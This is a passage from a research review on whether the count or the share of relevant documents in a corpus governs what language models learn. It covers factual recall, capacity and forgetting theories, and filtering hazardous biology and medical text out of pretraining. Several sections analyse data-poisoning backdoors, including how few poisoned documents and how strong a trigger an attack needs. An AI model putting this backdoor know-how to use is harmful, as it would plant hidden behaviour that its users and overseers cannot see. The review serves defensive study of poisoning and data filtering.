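P(s, o) is the proportion of paragraphs that contain both the subject and the object, and P(s) and P(o) are the proportions that contain each one. The better fit doesn't come from using proportions, because the fit would be identical if the first term were a count. Multiplying the formula by the number of paragraphs makes that change, and the extra factor disappears when the study takes the logarithm of the result and rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

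Comparing against other mentions of the subject and object improves the fit. The researchers give the example that a model recalls the location of NVIDIA's headquarters more easily than Apple's, because the word "Apple" appears in so many other contexts. This suggests that a fact's share of the text about its subject may matter, as it might for medical misinformation.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) weakly supports this idea. It measured how strongly different frequency measures correlate with how well a simple linear formula reproduces OLMo 3 7B's answers for a whole type of fact, such as countries and their capitals. The correlation was 0.46 for the number of documents containing both subject and object, and 0.55 for the proportion of the subject's documents that also contained the object, pooled across facts. The difference is small, and the frequency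 of the object alone had a slightly higher correlation than either.

### Comparisons between corpora

A proper test would train the same model, with the same settings, on corpora of different sizes. In one series of runs, every corpus would contain the same documents about a large set of real facts, and the additional text would mention none of those facts. In a second series, the number of relevant documents would grow in proportion to the corpus. If recall fell as the corpus grew in the first series, that would be evidence that the share matters, and if it rose in the second, that would be evidence that the count matters.

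The main difficulty would be keeping the extra text free of the chosen facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora from different sources and found that the order of facts by frequency was much the same in each, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Ordinary web text would therefore add documents about nearly everything, and a researcher would have to find and remove the ones about the chosen facts.

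None of these frequency studies ran such a test. *Hubble* ran one on planted passages, and dilution weakened memorisation. For real facts, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a comparison of three existing models. It tested whether one linear formula could approximate a model's internal calculation across a whole type of fact. The formula worked consistently once the subjects and objects appeared together in the training data at least 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and about 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

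OLMo-7B and GPT-J are similar in size, but OLMo-7B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, while GPT-J's corpus, the Pile, has about 300 billion by Nishida and colleagues' estimate. If the share set the threshold, OLMo-7B should have needed nearly seven times as many joint appearances as GPT-J, but it needed half as many. This counts against the strict share hypothesis, though the models also differ in design, training and the composition of their corpora, and the researchers counted joint appearances slightly differently for the two models.

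Comparing checkpoints also helps separate count from share, because a fact's exposures accumulate during training while its share stays roughly constant. Merullo and colleagues found that types of fact above the threshold had good linear formulas at every checkpoint, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. A thousand joint appearances in 41 billion tokens is a share almost 50 times larger than the same number in 2 trillion, so this result is again evidence for the count rather than the share. However, the types of fact that passed the threshold early were the most common ones, and may have been easier for other reasons.

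Results from the OLMo-7B checkpoints that Liu and colleagues tested suggest the opposite. English recall reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improved by 1.7 trillion, although each fact had appeared in training about eight times as often by then. On BLOOM's curve, an eightfold increase would add about 9 points to recall. The model may have already learned the English facts too well to show further gains, since recall in French, Spanish and Catalan kept improving.

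Neither checkpoint comparison is equivalent to training on a smaller corpus, because a checkpoint comes from an unfinished run. The comparisons also don't measure how much a model would forget if the same documents were spread through more text.

### What a gradual rise implies

No document count in the range covered by BLOOM's curve is clearly safe. Accuracy was already about 25% at 10 relevant documents, and it rose by roughly 10 points with each tenfold increase. Removing 90% of the documents about a fact would therefore lower the chance of recall by only about 10 points, provided that differences between facts are a good guide to what happens when the same fact loses documents. Any tolerance set from the curve relies on the same assumption.

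Individual facts may still have thresholds, as the invented biographies did. Each point on the curve is an average over many questions, and a model may need 20 documents for one fact and 20,000 for another. If these thresholds were spread evenly along the logarithmic axis, the average would rise in a straight line even if the model learned each fact abruptly.

A model can also learn a fact from far fewer documents than the linear-formula thresholds suggest. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in its corpus. This task is easier than recalling one person's birthplace because there are few constellations to choose from.

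Part of the difference between facts may come from other text about the same subject. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training existing models on updated facts and found that an entity's frequency in the original corpus was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned or retained the update. Models learned new facts about common entities but soon lost much of the gain, and they retained few of the new facts about rare ones. *LMEnt* likewise found that learning and forgetting between checkpoints were both more common for more frequent facts. An additional document may therefore teach a model more when the corpus already covers the document's subject well.

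### Whether rare questions are just harder

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on questions about rare facts because those questions are harder. They used questions from Natural Questions that five people had answered independently, and scored one person's answers against those of the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas models were least accurate on them.

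The people could read the relevant Wikipedia text, so this comparison measures how hard the answers were to find rather than to remember. GPT-Neo models given the right paragraph showed the same pattern as the people, so the rare questions were probably not badly worded or confusing. In *NanoKnow*, though, accuracy still rose somewhat with frequency even when the model could read a passage containing the answer. Common answers may be easier to pick out, or prior knowledge may help a model read. Difficulty could therefore account for a small part of the slope, but it can't explain why accuracy fell after retraining.

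### Documents that the counts miss

Entity counts also miss documents. A page that calls Dante "the author of the *Divine Comedy*" may state his birthplace without naming him, and a linker can fail to recognise a nickname. The number of documents that state a rare fact may be several times the recorded count, or well below it because some counted documents are irrelevant. These errors make the curve least reliable at its left-hand end, where a few documents make a large proportional difference.

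The name used for a subject also affects test results. Nishida and colleagues asked 13 models the same questions using different names for each subject. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of this model on PopQA, changing only the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of pairs. Small spelling changes made the least difference, and initials were especially difficult.

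The team then counted mentions in the corpora of the three model families with public data, including OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy depended on how often the particular name appeared, and usually also on how often the entity appeared under any name. A document that uses one name can help a model answer a question that uses another, but not reliably. Counting all the documents together therefore overstates how much they help with any one question.

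Counting names without the associated facts can fail to predict how much a model relies on background knowledge. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much worse OLMo-3-7B-Think answered questions about the text. The drop in performance was no greater for documents whose names were common in the model's training corpus (the correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero). The model could read each document during the test, so the result concerns the use of background knowledge more than recall.

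### What a wrong answer leaves open

A model may fail to produce a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues tested this in 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the Wikipedia text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. The leading models had stored nearly all the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

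Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but it counted as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly. Comparing common and rare facts is more informative because the same scoring rules applied to both. In the leading models, rare facts were only a few points less likely to be stored than common ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. The slope of a recall curve may therefore reflect how easily a model retrieves facts as well as how many it has stored.

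The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training data, and the team judged rarity by page views. A fact on a seldom-read Wikipedia page may still appear in the corpus many times, so the results don't show that models store facts found in only a handful of web documents. But they show that a direct question can miss stored knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that the sampling method can hide it too, because common settings discard unlikely words, which may include the right answer to a rare question. A low score at the low-frequency end of the curve is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the facts than a high score at the high-frequency end is that it has them.

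## Theories of when the count or the share decides

Dilution made models learn biographies and passages much less well but had little visible effect on a simple backdoor. Theories of learning suggest several reasons for this difference. A model may fail to learn a fact because it lacks the capacity to store it, sees it too few times, or forgets it between exposures. If capacity is the limit, the share decides what the model learns, and if the number of exposures is the limit, the count decides. Forgetting can produce either result, depending on how long training lasts.

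### Which facts are worth storing

Gu and colleagues explain their biography results by treating a fully trained model as having a fixed capacity of M bits. They assume that the model uses this capacity to minimize its average loss. This is like packing a knapsack by taking the items with the most value per kilogram first.

The value of storing a fact, per bit of a model's capacity, depends only on how frequent the fact is in the corpus. Suppose a fact takes H bits to store and has frequency f, the number of times it comes up divided by the total number of tokens. A model that has stored the fact saves H bits of loss each time it comes up, which lowers the average loss by f × H bits per token. Since the fact takes up H bits of capacity, each of those bits lowers the average loss by f bits per token, regardless of H.

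Web text competes for the same space. Its loss falls roughly as a power of the model's capacity:

web loss = C + A × M^(−α)

C and A are constants, and α measures how quickly extra capacity helps. (This α is unrelated to the earlier exponent for corpus size.) The saving from one more bit spent on web text is the slope of the curve, A × α ÷ M^(α+1). The slope is steep for a small model, which has many common patterns still to learn, and flattens as the model grows. A fact is worth storing only if f is greater than the slope, so the threshold frequency is

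f\* ∝ 1 ÷ M^(α+1)

Below f\*, the model lowers its loss more by storing web text than by storing the fact, however many times the fact appears in training. This would explain why a 70-million-parameter model learned nothing about people whose biographies appeared 3,000 times in training. The change at the threshold is abrupt because all the biographies are equally common and become worth storing at the same point.

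The formula for f\* does not contain the size of the corpus. If each document states the fact once, the number of documents needed for a given model is therefore f\* × T, which grows in proportion to the corpus, as the share hypothesis predicts.

But this answer was almost inevitable, because the theory describes a model that has already trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity, so the number of training examples does not appear in it. The theory gives the frequency below which no amount of training is enough, but not the number of exposures needed above it. It also assumes that the facts and the web text share no information, whereas real documents on a technical subject share a good deal with the general text around them.

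### How well the formula fits

Gu and colleagues tested the exponent with 10,000 biographies divided into 100 groups, some much more common than others. The biographies made up 1% of the training tokens. For each model size, the team found the most common group on which accuracy was below 80%. The frequency of that group was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The loss on web text gave an α of 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. With exponents in this range, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 to 19 times rarer.

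The exponent is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. In the main biography runs, the 70-million-parameter model began to learn when each biography's share was between about 0.00008% and 0.00009%, and the 410-million-parameter model began when it was between 0.000025% and 0.000028%. These thresholds give an exponent of only 0.6 to 0.75. The comparison is rough because the two models saw different numbers of biographies and the smaller one improved more gradually, but it matters whether the exponent is above or below 1.

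The team also looked for the threshold in already trained models, using PopQA questions and the popularity of each subject on Wikipedia. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the popularity a subject needed for 60% accuracy generally fell as a power of model size, though the rate differed between families. The team used a line fitted to 30 models to estimate GPT-4's size at 514 billion parameters, but the relationship is loose, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. These results support the prediction that larger models can learn rarer facts, but like other curves of recall against frequency, they cannot show whether the threshold is a share or a count.

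### How a share threshold can look like a constant count

The formula suggests that in poisoning experiments the threshold count slowly declines as the model and its corpus grow together, although this is an inference that Gu and colleagues do not report. Suppose capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, N. Under compute-optimal training, the corpus is also proportional to N. The threshold count, f\* × T, then varies as N × N^(−α−1), or N^(−α), because the threshold share falls slightly faster than the corpus grows.

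Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, a 22-fold range. The table shows the formula's results for the largest model, assuming that the smallest needed exactly 250 documents.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion, measured exponent (1.152) | 13 billion, predicted exponent (1.283) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (tokens) | 12 billion | 260 billion | 260 billion |
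| Threshold share (smallest model = 1) | 1 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| Threshold count | 250 | 157 | 105 |

The threshold count falls by 37% or 58%. In an experiment with only 100, 250 and 500 documents, 100 would fail and 250 would work at both sizes, as Souly and colleagues found. The perplexity curves are also consistent with a modest decline, since they began to climb after fewer documents in the larger models.

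Each model could therefore have a strict share threshold even if the threshold count is nearly constant across compute-optimal models. This depends on the exponent being above 1. If the exponent were 0.7, the threshold count would rise 2.5-fold over the same range.

This explanation does not fit the runs that changed the size of the corpus but not the model. A corpus four times larger should have required four times as many documents, but the number needed grew at most 2.5-fold for the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters. Something other than a capacity threshold must have caused the runs with 100 documents to fail.

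### Whether the poisoned documents were above the threshold

One possible reconciliation is that the poisoned documents were common enough in every run to be worth storing, and 100 exposures were too few for the model to learn the behaviour. The biography experiments allow a rough check of this explanation.

For the 410-million-parameter model, the threshold share of 0.000025% to 0.000028% equals one appearance of a 100-token biography every 360 to 400 million tokens. The table adjusts this threshold for model size using the measured exponent of 1.152, then gives the poisoned documents' share as a multiple of the adjusted threshold.

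| Model and corpus | 250 documents, by share of tokens | 250 documents, by number of appearances | 100 documents, by number of appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, 12 billion tokens | about 200 | about 12 | about 5 |
| 600 million, 24 billion tokens | about 100 | about 6 | about 2 |
| 2 billion, 80 billion tokens | about 125 | about 7 | about 3 |
| 13 billion, 260 billion tokens | about 330 | about 20 | about 8 |

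The two measures differ because a poisoned document was about 17 times as long as a biography. The theory counts the times stored information improves a prediction. If a backdoor improves the prediction of many tokens in each document, the share of tokens is the better measure. If it helps at only one point, the number of appearances is better, and the margin above the threshold is much smaller. Even 100 documents were above the threshold on either measure, so they may have failed because there were too few exposures.

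The estimate has several weaknesses. It applies a threshold for biographies to a backdoor, and learning a backdoor might reduce loss by more or less per bit of capacity. It extends a relationship to a model 32 times larger than the one the threshold came from. It also compares models trained for different lengths of time relative to their size. With the lower exponents of 0.6 to 0.75, 250 documents in the largest model would have appeared at only about three to five times the threshold frequency, and 100 documents would have been barely above it.

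The reconciliation also requires that the number of exposures a model needs no longer depends on the share once the share is well above the threshold. The biography runs don't establish this. The curve that Gu and colleagues fitted to training time implies that a model needed more than three times as many exposures to reach 40% accuracy when r was 0.4 as when it was 0.8. Those values of r are only about 1.3 and 2.7 times the value at which that model began to learn. Since r cannot exceed 1, the same design could not test a share ten or a hundred times the threshold.

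A longer training run could test the idea directly. In the 600-million-parameter model, 250 documents should fall to the threshold in a corpus of about 150 billion tokens if the threshold depends on appearances, or about 2.5 trillion if it depends on the share of tokens. In larger corpora, the number of documents needed should grow in proportion to the corpus. Souly and colleagues' runs at this model size stopped at 24 billion tokens, well short of both.

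### A minimum number of examples

An older theory includes both a capacity limit and a minimum count. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a simple skill, and a model either has it or doesn't. Some quanta are useful far more often than others. If they are ranked by how often they are useful, the frequency for the k-th is proportional to 1 ÷ k^(α+1).

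In this theory, either model size or data can limit how far down the ranking a model gets. If each quantum takes the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters can hold a number of quanta proportional to N. The rarest quantum it holds has a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ N^(α+1), the same form as the threshold of Gu and colleagues. If data is the limit, the model learns a quantum only when the training set contains at least a fixed number of examples of it, τ.

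Michaud and colleagues work out these limits separately. If both apply at once, the number of examples a model needs is whichever is larger:

n\* = max(τ, f\* × T)

Suppose τ is 200 and f\* is one example per billion tokens. The model then needs 200 examples in any corpus of up to 200 billion tokens, and the count hypothesis holds. Above that size, the number needed grows in proportion to the corpus, reaching 1,000 at a trillion tokens. A larger model has a lower f\*, so the count would remain decisive in larger corpora. The formula reconciles the poisoning and biography results by placing the poisoning runs in the range where the number needed is constant and the biography runs in the range where it grows.

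The theory assumes the minimum τ and does not derive it from how training works. The evidence comes mainly from an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a small network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The team made some subtasks much more common than others and varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The networks learned each subtask abruptly once they had enough data, and learned the common ones first.

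The pattern was less clear in language models. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but the loss on most tokens fell in several stages. They suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta. A body of technical knowledge would draw on many, so there may be no single minimum number of documents needed to learn it, even if there is one for each fact within it.

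For training that uses each example once, the theory also assumes that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, so every quantum needs the same number of exposures. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how steeply loss falls as training continues. A possible explanation is that language models need fewer exposures to learn rare skills than common ones, perhaps because they can build on what they have already learned.

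### Learning and forgetting

A model can also show both count-like and share-like behaviour without any limit on capacity. Suppose each exposure strengthens a fact by the same amount and other text gradually erodes the gain. Let m be the number of tokens over which a gain shrinks to about 37% of its original size. If n exposures are spread evenly through a corpus of T tokens, the strength that remains at the end is

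strength = (1 − e^(−T/m)) ÷ (1 − e^(−T/(n × m)))

where one fresh exposure has a strength of 1. The table shows the result for 250 exposures when m is 100 billion tokens, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Corpus (tokens) | Gap between exposures | Strength at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 40 million | 238 |
| 100 billion | 400 million | 158 |
| 1 trillion | 4 billion | 26 |
| 10 trillion | 40 billion | 3 |

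When the corpus is much smaller than the model's memory, m, the model keeps nearly everything it gains, so the strength of what it learns is close to the number of exposures. When the corpus is much larger than m, only recent exposures still matter. Their number depends on how densely the documents appear in the text, so the share decides. The change is gradual as the corpus grows relative to m.

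In this example, quadrupling the corpus from 6 to 24 billion tokens would raise the number of documents needed by only about 9%, which the runs of Souly and colleagues could not have detected. Even if m were 10 billion tokens, the number would only double, which is also consistent with their results. Forgetting can therefore explain the fixed-model runs without a capacity threshold, but it would still make dilution matter in a much larger corpus.

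The formula is a simplification. The forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured was roughly logarithmic, so no single value of m describes it. The change from count to share would probably happen over a wider range of corpus sizes than in the table.

A backdoor may also fade more slowly than a fact. A training step on clean text mainly changes the parameters that affect predictions about that text. If a rare trigger relies on parameters that ordinary text seldom uses, most steps will barely change the association between the trigger and its response. Clean text is more likely to overwrite a fact such as a person's birthplace, because the model handles it with many of the same parameters it uses for millions of other names and places. Weight decay weakens both, since it shrinks every parameter regardless of the text.

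One detail of the Pythia experiments fits this explanation. After poisoning, the models sometimes switched to German in response to a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training soon corrected this mistake, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. The mistake may have relied on parameters that the models also use for ordinary text, and the response to the real trigger on more specialised ones. This is still a guess, because the similar phrase was presumably rare in clean text too, and the team did not measure how much the parameters overlapped.

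If a model's capacity is the limit, diluting the documents should reduce what it learns from them only when the added text contains new information to store. Consistent with this, Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss when they diluted biographies with those of 1,000 other people, repeated many times. If forgetting is the limit instead, it should matter when the documents appear in training. Wei and colleagues found in *Hubble* that a model did not retain passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

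With r fixed, a larger batch contains more biographies per training step but the same number per token. Gu and colleagues saw similar learning at every batch size they tried, and concluded that learning depends on frequency per token. The capacity theory predicts this result because the loss is an average over tokens. However, Chang and colleagues measured much faster forgetting per token with small batches. Capacity and forgetting probably both limit learning, with capacity more important for a small model given a million facts and forgetting more important for a few varied passages in a long run.

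### Trigger strength and the poisoned share

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a theory specific to backdoors. They study a very simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of one group and mislabels those points. The trigger's strength, s, is how far it moves each point. The theory gives the lowest strength at which the attack reaches a chosen success rate.

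For a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary, the attack's success depends on π × s², where s is the trigger's strength. The poisoned points tilt the boundary slightly, and a stronger trigger both increases the tilt and pushes test points further across the boundary. A classifier that can learn a new feature develops a detector for the trigger, with sensitivity proportional to π × s². The detector's response also grows with the square of the trigger's strength, so success depends on π × s⁴.

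The trigger strength needed is therefore proportional to π^(−1/2) without feature learning and π^(−1/4) with it, where π is the poisoned share. If that share falls 100-fold, the trigger must be ten times stronger without feature learning and 3.2 times stronger with it. In a test with simulated data based on images of handwritten digits, poisoning 1% of one group gave an attack success rate of 97% with feature learning and 15% without it.

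Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant count. It shows why a falling share may hinder an attacker less than older theories suggested, but the share still matters because, for a given trigger, a smaller π always weakens the attack. The share of poisoned tokens in the compute-optimal runs of Souly and colleagues fell 22-fold between the smallest model and the largest. The formula would then require a trigger about 2.2 times stronger. The trigger stayed the same, so the larger models would have to be about twice as sensitive to it. That is possible, but larger models being more sensitive can't explain the runs at a fixed model size, where a corpus four times larger would require a trigger about 1.4 times stronger.

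Like the capacity theory, this one describes training on unlimited data, so it cannot account for a minimum number of examples. The experiments that produced its curves used 10,000 training points and poisoned shares of 1% to 36%, thousands of times higher than those in the pretraining runs. The paper leaves finite training sets to future work.

### How poisoned text harms ordinary predictions

In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the damage to predictions on clean text was proportional to ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share of the tokens. They proposed a theory to explain why a was not a whole number.

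In a simple, smooth model of learning, the exponent a would be 2. A small share ε of corrupted data moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, a small move from there raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance. Halving the corrupted share would therefore cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues show that a fractional exponent requires a less smooth model. They propose data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, combined with a cap on how much any one example can influence the model.

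They work this out for a model with many separate parameters, each of which learns only from the examples that concern it. When each parameter receives little clean data, a single corrupted example can badly distort the parameter it reaches, and ε, the corrupted share, determines how many parameters this happens to. When clean data is ample, every parameter receives many clean and corrupted examples, and ε determines how far the corrupted ones shift the result. For one typical distribution of the data, the damage is proportional to the square root of ε in the first case and to ε itself in the second. A 100-fold cut in the corrupted share would reduce the damage 10-fold when clean data is scarce and 100-fold when it is ample.

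The model also suggests why the kind of clean data matters. If the number of corrupted examples is fixed, adding clean data does not change how many of them reach each parameter. The added data helps only if it includes clean examples about the same thing as the corrupted ones. The same may be true of medical misinformation.

Halder and colleagues connect the theory to language models by adding the length of training, t. Under some conditions, the damage is proportional to ε × t^γ, where ε is the corrupted share of the text, because corrupted text has more influence the longer training continues. If the number of corrupted tokens is fixed and t grows in proportion to the corpus, ε falls as 1 ÷ t and the damage varies as t^(γ−1). A γ of 0 would match the share hypothesis, and a γ of 1 would match the count hypothesis. γ must be above 0 in the theory, so dilution should reduce the damage by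 less than it reduces the share. This inference is loose because the theory measures t from a late checkpoint rather than from the start of training.

The team used larger corrupted shares than backdoor studies do and warns that the power law may not hold for very small shares. The law also describes a general loss of quality, whereas a few hundred documents could teach a model a specific fact without measurably changing its average loss on clean text.

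## What models learn from corpora filtered imperfectly

More direct evidence comes from models trained on corpora from which a filter removed most, but not all, documents on a subject. Planted documents are only a substitute for the documents a filter misses.

### Filtering biology text

After the main pretraining stage, O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on a further 50 billion tokens, with more scientific papers and worked questions. They filtered the data for both stages. The strict filter removed every document that the term list flagged, which came to 8.42% in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. A two-step filter ran a classifier on the flagged documents and removed only those classified as being about the target subject. This lowered the proportion removed in the final stage to 4.96%.

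The team measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of biology questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so the team used two stricter versions, on which guessing would score 25%. The first kept 868 multiple-choice questions, after removing those that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In the second, which had 1,076 questions, the options were never presented together, and the team checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

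| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Two-stage | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

Every filter brought the score with hidden options down to about chance, with little loss of general knowledge. The four filtered models differed by less than 3 points on either biology test. With this many questions, luck alone could move a score by about 3 points in either direction, so the results don't show which filter worked best. The classifier let through almost half of the documents flagged in the final stage without a clear rise in biology scores. Many of those documents were probably false alarms, because the term list had low precision.

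The team also released a model trained with a much weaker filter, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage, but left it out of the main experiments. Testing this model would show how much more a model learns when many more target documents survive. It would not separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share, because both would be higher than in the other filtered models.

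### How much the survivors taught

A model that scores near chance after filtering may still have learned a little from the surviving documents. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance with the options hidden, although it had trained on all the target documents. On BLOOM's recall curve, each tenfold cut in relevant documents lowered accuracy by about 10 points. If the filter removed 98.21% of the target documents, it cut their number 56-fold, which would lower accuracy by about 17 points on that curve. A drop that large would take the unfiltered model's score below chance, where the test can't measure it. This is only a rough comparison, because BLOOM's curve comes from a different kind of test.

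On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models still scored about 10 points above chance. Hazardous documents that survived the filter could explain some of this, but so could clues in the questions. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to make the filtering more effective, but this often raised the models' biology scores. False documents should not teach correct answers, and the team suspects that familiarity with biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

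The team inferred from the filter's recall that it had probably removed the vast majority of target documents, but did not count the survivors directly. The recall figure is almost no help in estimating how many ordinary web pages survived. The web pages in the labelled test set came from documents that the term list had already flagged, so the list could hardly miss them. Recall was 98.02% without those pages and 98.21% with them, as expected if the list caught every one. The documents it missed were therefore scientific papers and rewritten versions of papers. Web pages that discuss the subject without using two listed terms were not in the test set, so nobody knows how many stayed in the corpus.

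### How much text it takes to relearn a subject

Training a filtered model on the missing subject gives separate evidence of how many documents a model needs to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 24,453 biology papers, including those the test questions were based on. Training covered each paper twice, for 305 million tokens and about 49,000 exposures in total. They report that the filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning throughout.

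This is strong evidence that a model of this size would not have learned the whole subject from a few hundred surviving documents. The models had nearly 200 times as many exposures as the 250 that implanted the gibberish backdoor, with no other text to dilute them. However, fine-tuning used a much lower learning rate than pretraining, so the models probably learned less from each exposure. A model could also learn a few facts from far fewer documents without much effect on its overall score.

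Shilov and colleagues measured relearning in a smaller model, with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. About 3.7% of those tokens, or 137 million, were in articles classified as biology. One filter removed only these articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The team then fine-tuned each filtered model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens of biology after the first filter and 92 million after the stricter one, or about two-thirds of the biology tokens removed.

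The stricter filter also left the model with a higher loss on biology at the end of pretraining. The other model had therefore learned some biology from articles on neighbouring subjects, even though they weren't labelled as biology. A developer who counts only the surviving documents on the target subject would overlook this source of knowledge. Loss is a broad measure, though, and a lower loss on biology articles may reflect vocabulary and style as well as facts.

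### Filtering medical text at different model sizes

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on compute-optimal amounts of educational web text. They compared a filter that discarded whole documents with two that acted on individual tokens. Under both token filters, they did not train the model to predict medical tokens, but one filter left those tokens in the text and the other replaced each with a placeholder.

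To compare models of different sizes, the researchers calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model with medical tokens replaced, it was about 1/7,000 of the power the filtered model had used. With document filtering, it was about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

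The figure of 7,000 is uncertain. In compute-optimal training, compute grows roughly as the square of model size, so models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters span only about a 900-fold range of compute. The estimate therefore seems to depend on extrapolating the curve for unfiltered models below the smallest model tested. The figure for document filtering lies well within the tested range.

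Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The same classifier should miss about the same proportion of medical text in every corpus, so from the smallest model to the largest, the surviving text's share would stay about the same while its amount grew about 30-fold. If larger models needed only a fixed number of surviving documents to learn medicine, as the count hypothesis holds, the filter should have lost its effect at some size, but it did not in this range.

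Filtered models still improved on medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. The larger filtered models had both more capacity and more surviving documents to learn from, so the improvement doesn't show which mattered. The researchers warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn dangerous capabilities from the few samples that filtering misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

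In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter after the first 40% of training made it about ten times less effective. Medical text from early in training therefore had a lasting effect, unlike the early passages in *Hubble*. The medical text was far more abundant and repeated the same ideas many times, which may explain the difference.

### How much labelling errors matter

The researchers tested how many errors a filter can tolerate by adding errors to their best classifier, which already disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. They reversed a random selection of its decisions, which left some medical tokens in training and dropped some harmless ones. Reversing 10% of the decisions raises the error rate to about 19%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each error level.

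Even a small rise in a low error rate made filtering much less effective, while further errors in an already poor filter made less difference. This resembles the logarithmic curves of factual recall, so halving the number of surviving documents may achieve less than one would hope. But the filter made errors in both directions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of surviving medical text, and the corpus for each model size stayed the same.

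A weak classifier could still make a useful filter if the researchers lowered the threshold for removal. They tried removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Removing more text suppressed medical ability more strongly, but it also made a model of any given size worse at other subjects. A sufficiently large model could recover much of that lost general ability from the remaining text.

### Short passages inside other documents

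In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the token classifier labeled no tokens as medical in about 23% of documents, and more than a tenth of tokens as medical in 37%. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, so at least 19% were more than a tenth medical and stayed in the corpus. Only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

In these figures, the number of survivors depends heavily on how a hazardous document is defined. More than half of the corpus counts as survivors if one medical sentence is enough, but there are very few survivors if most of the document has to be medical. Token labels avoid this problem, but many tokens that a classifier labels as medical, such as the names of common illnesses, would teach a model almost nothing.

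The better results from token filtering suggest that the models learned something from the scattered passages. At 521 million parameters, a token filter could suppress medical knowledge as strongly as a document filter while preserving more knowledge of biology. The researchers also point to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Users could get basic French out of it even though its training documents were in English, with an occasional short phrase in French.

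### Varying how much Spanish gets through

Shilov and colleagues tested imperfect filtering more directly, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They translated a large set of simple English children's stories into Spanish, mixed the two versions, and trained models of up to 64 million parameters. Because they knew the language of every story, they could set exactly what proportion of the Spanish a simulated filter missed.

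The model's loss on Spanish fell quickly when even a small proportion of the Spanish text got through, so the first surviving documents again had the largest effect. Even a small proportion was a lot of text in this experiment. The team reports that 20% of the Spanish was 144 million tokens, so a filter that missed 1% would leave about 7 million, or roughly 1.5% of the remaining corpus. Surviving documents would normally make up a far smaller share of a large web corpus.

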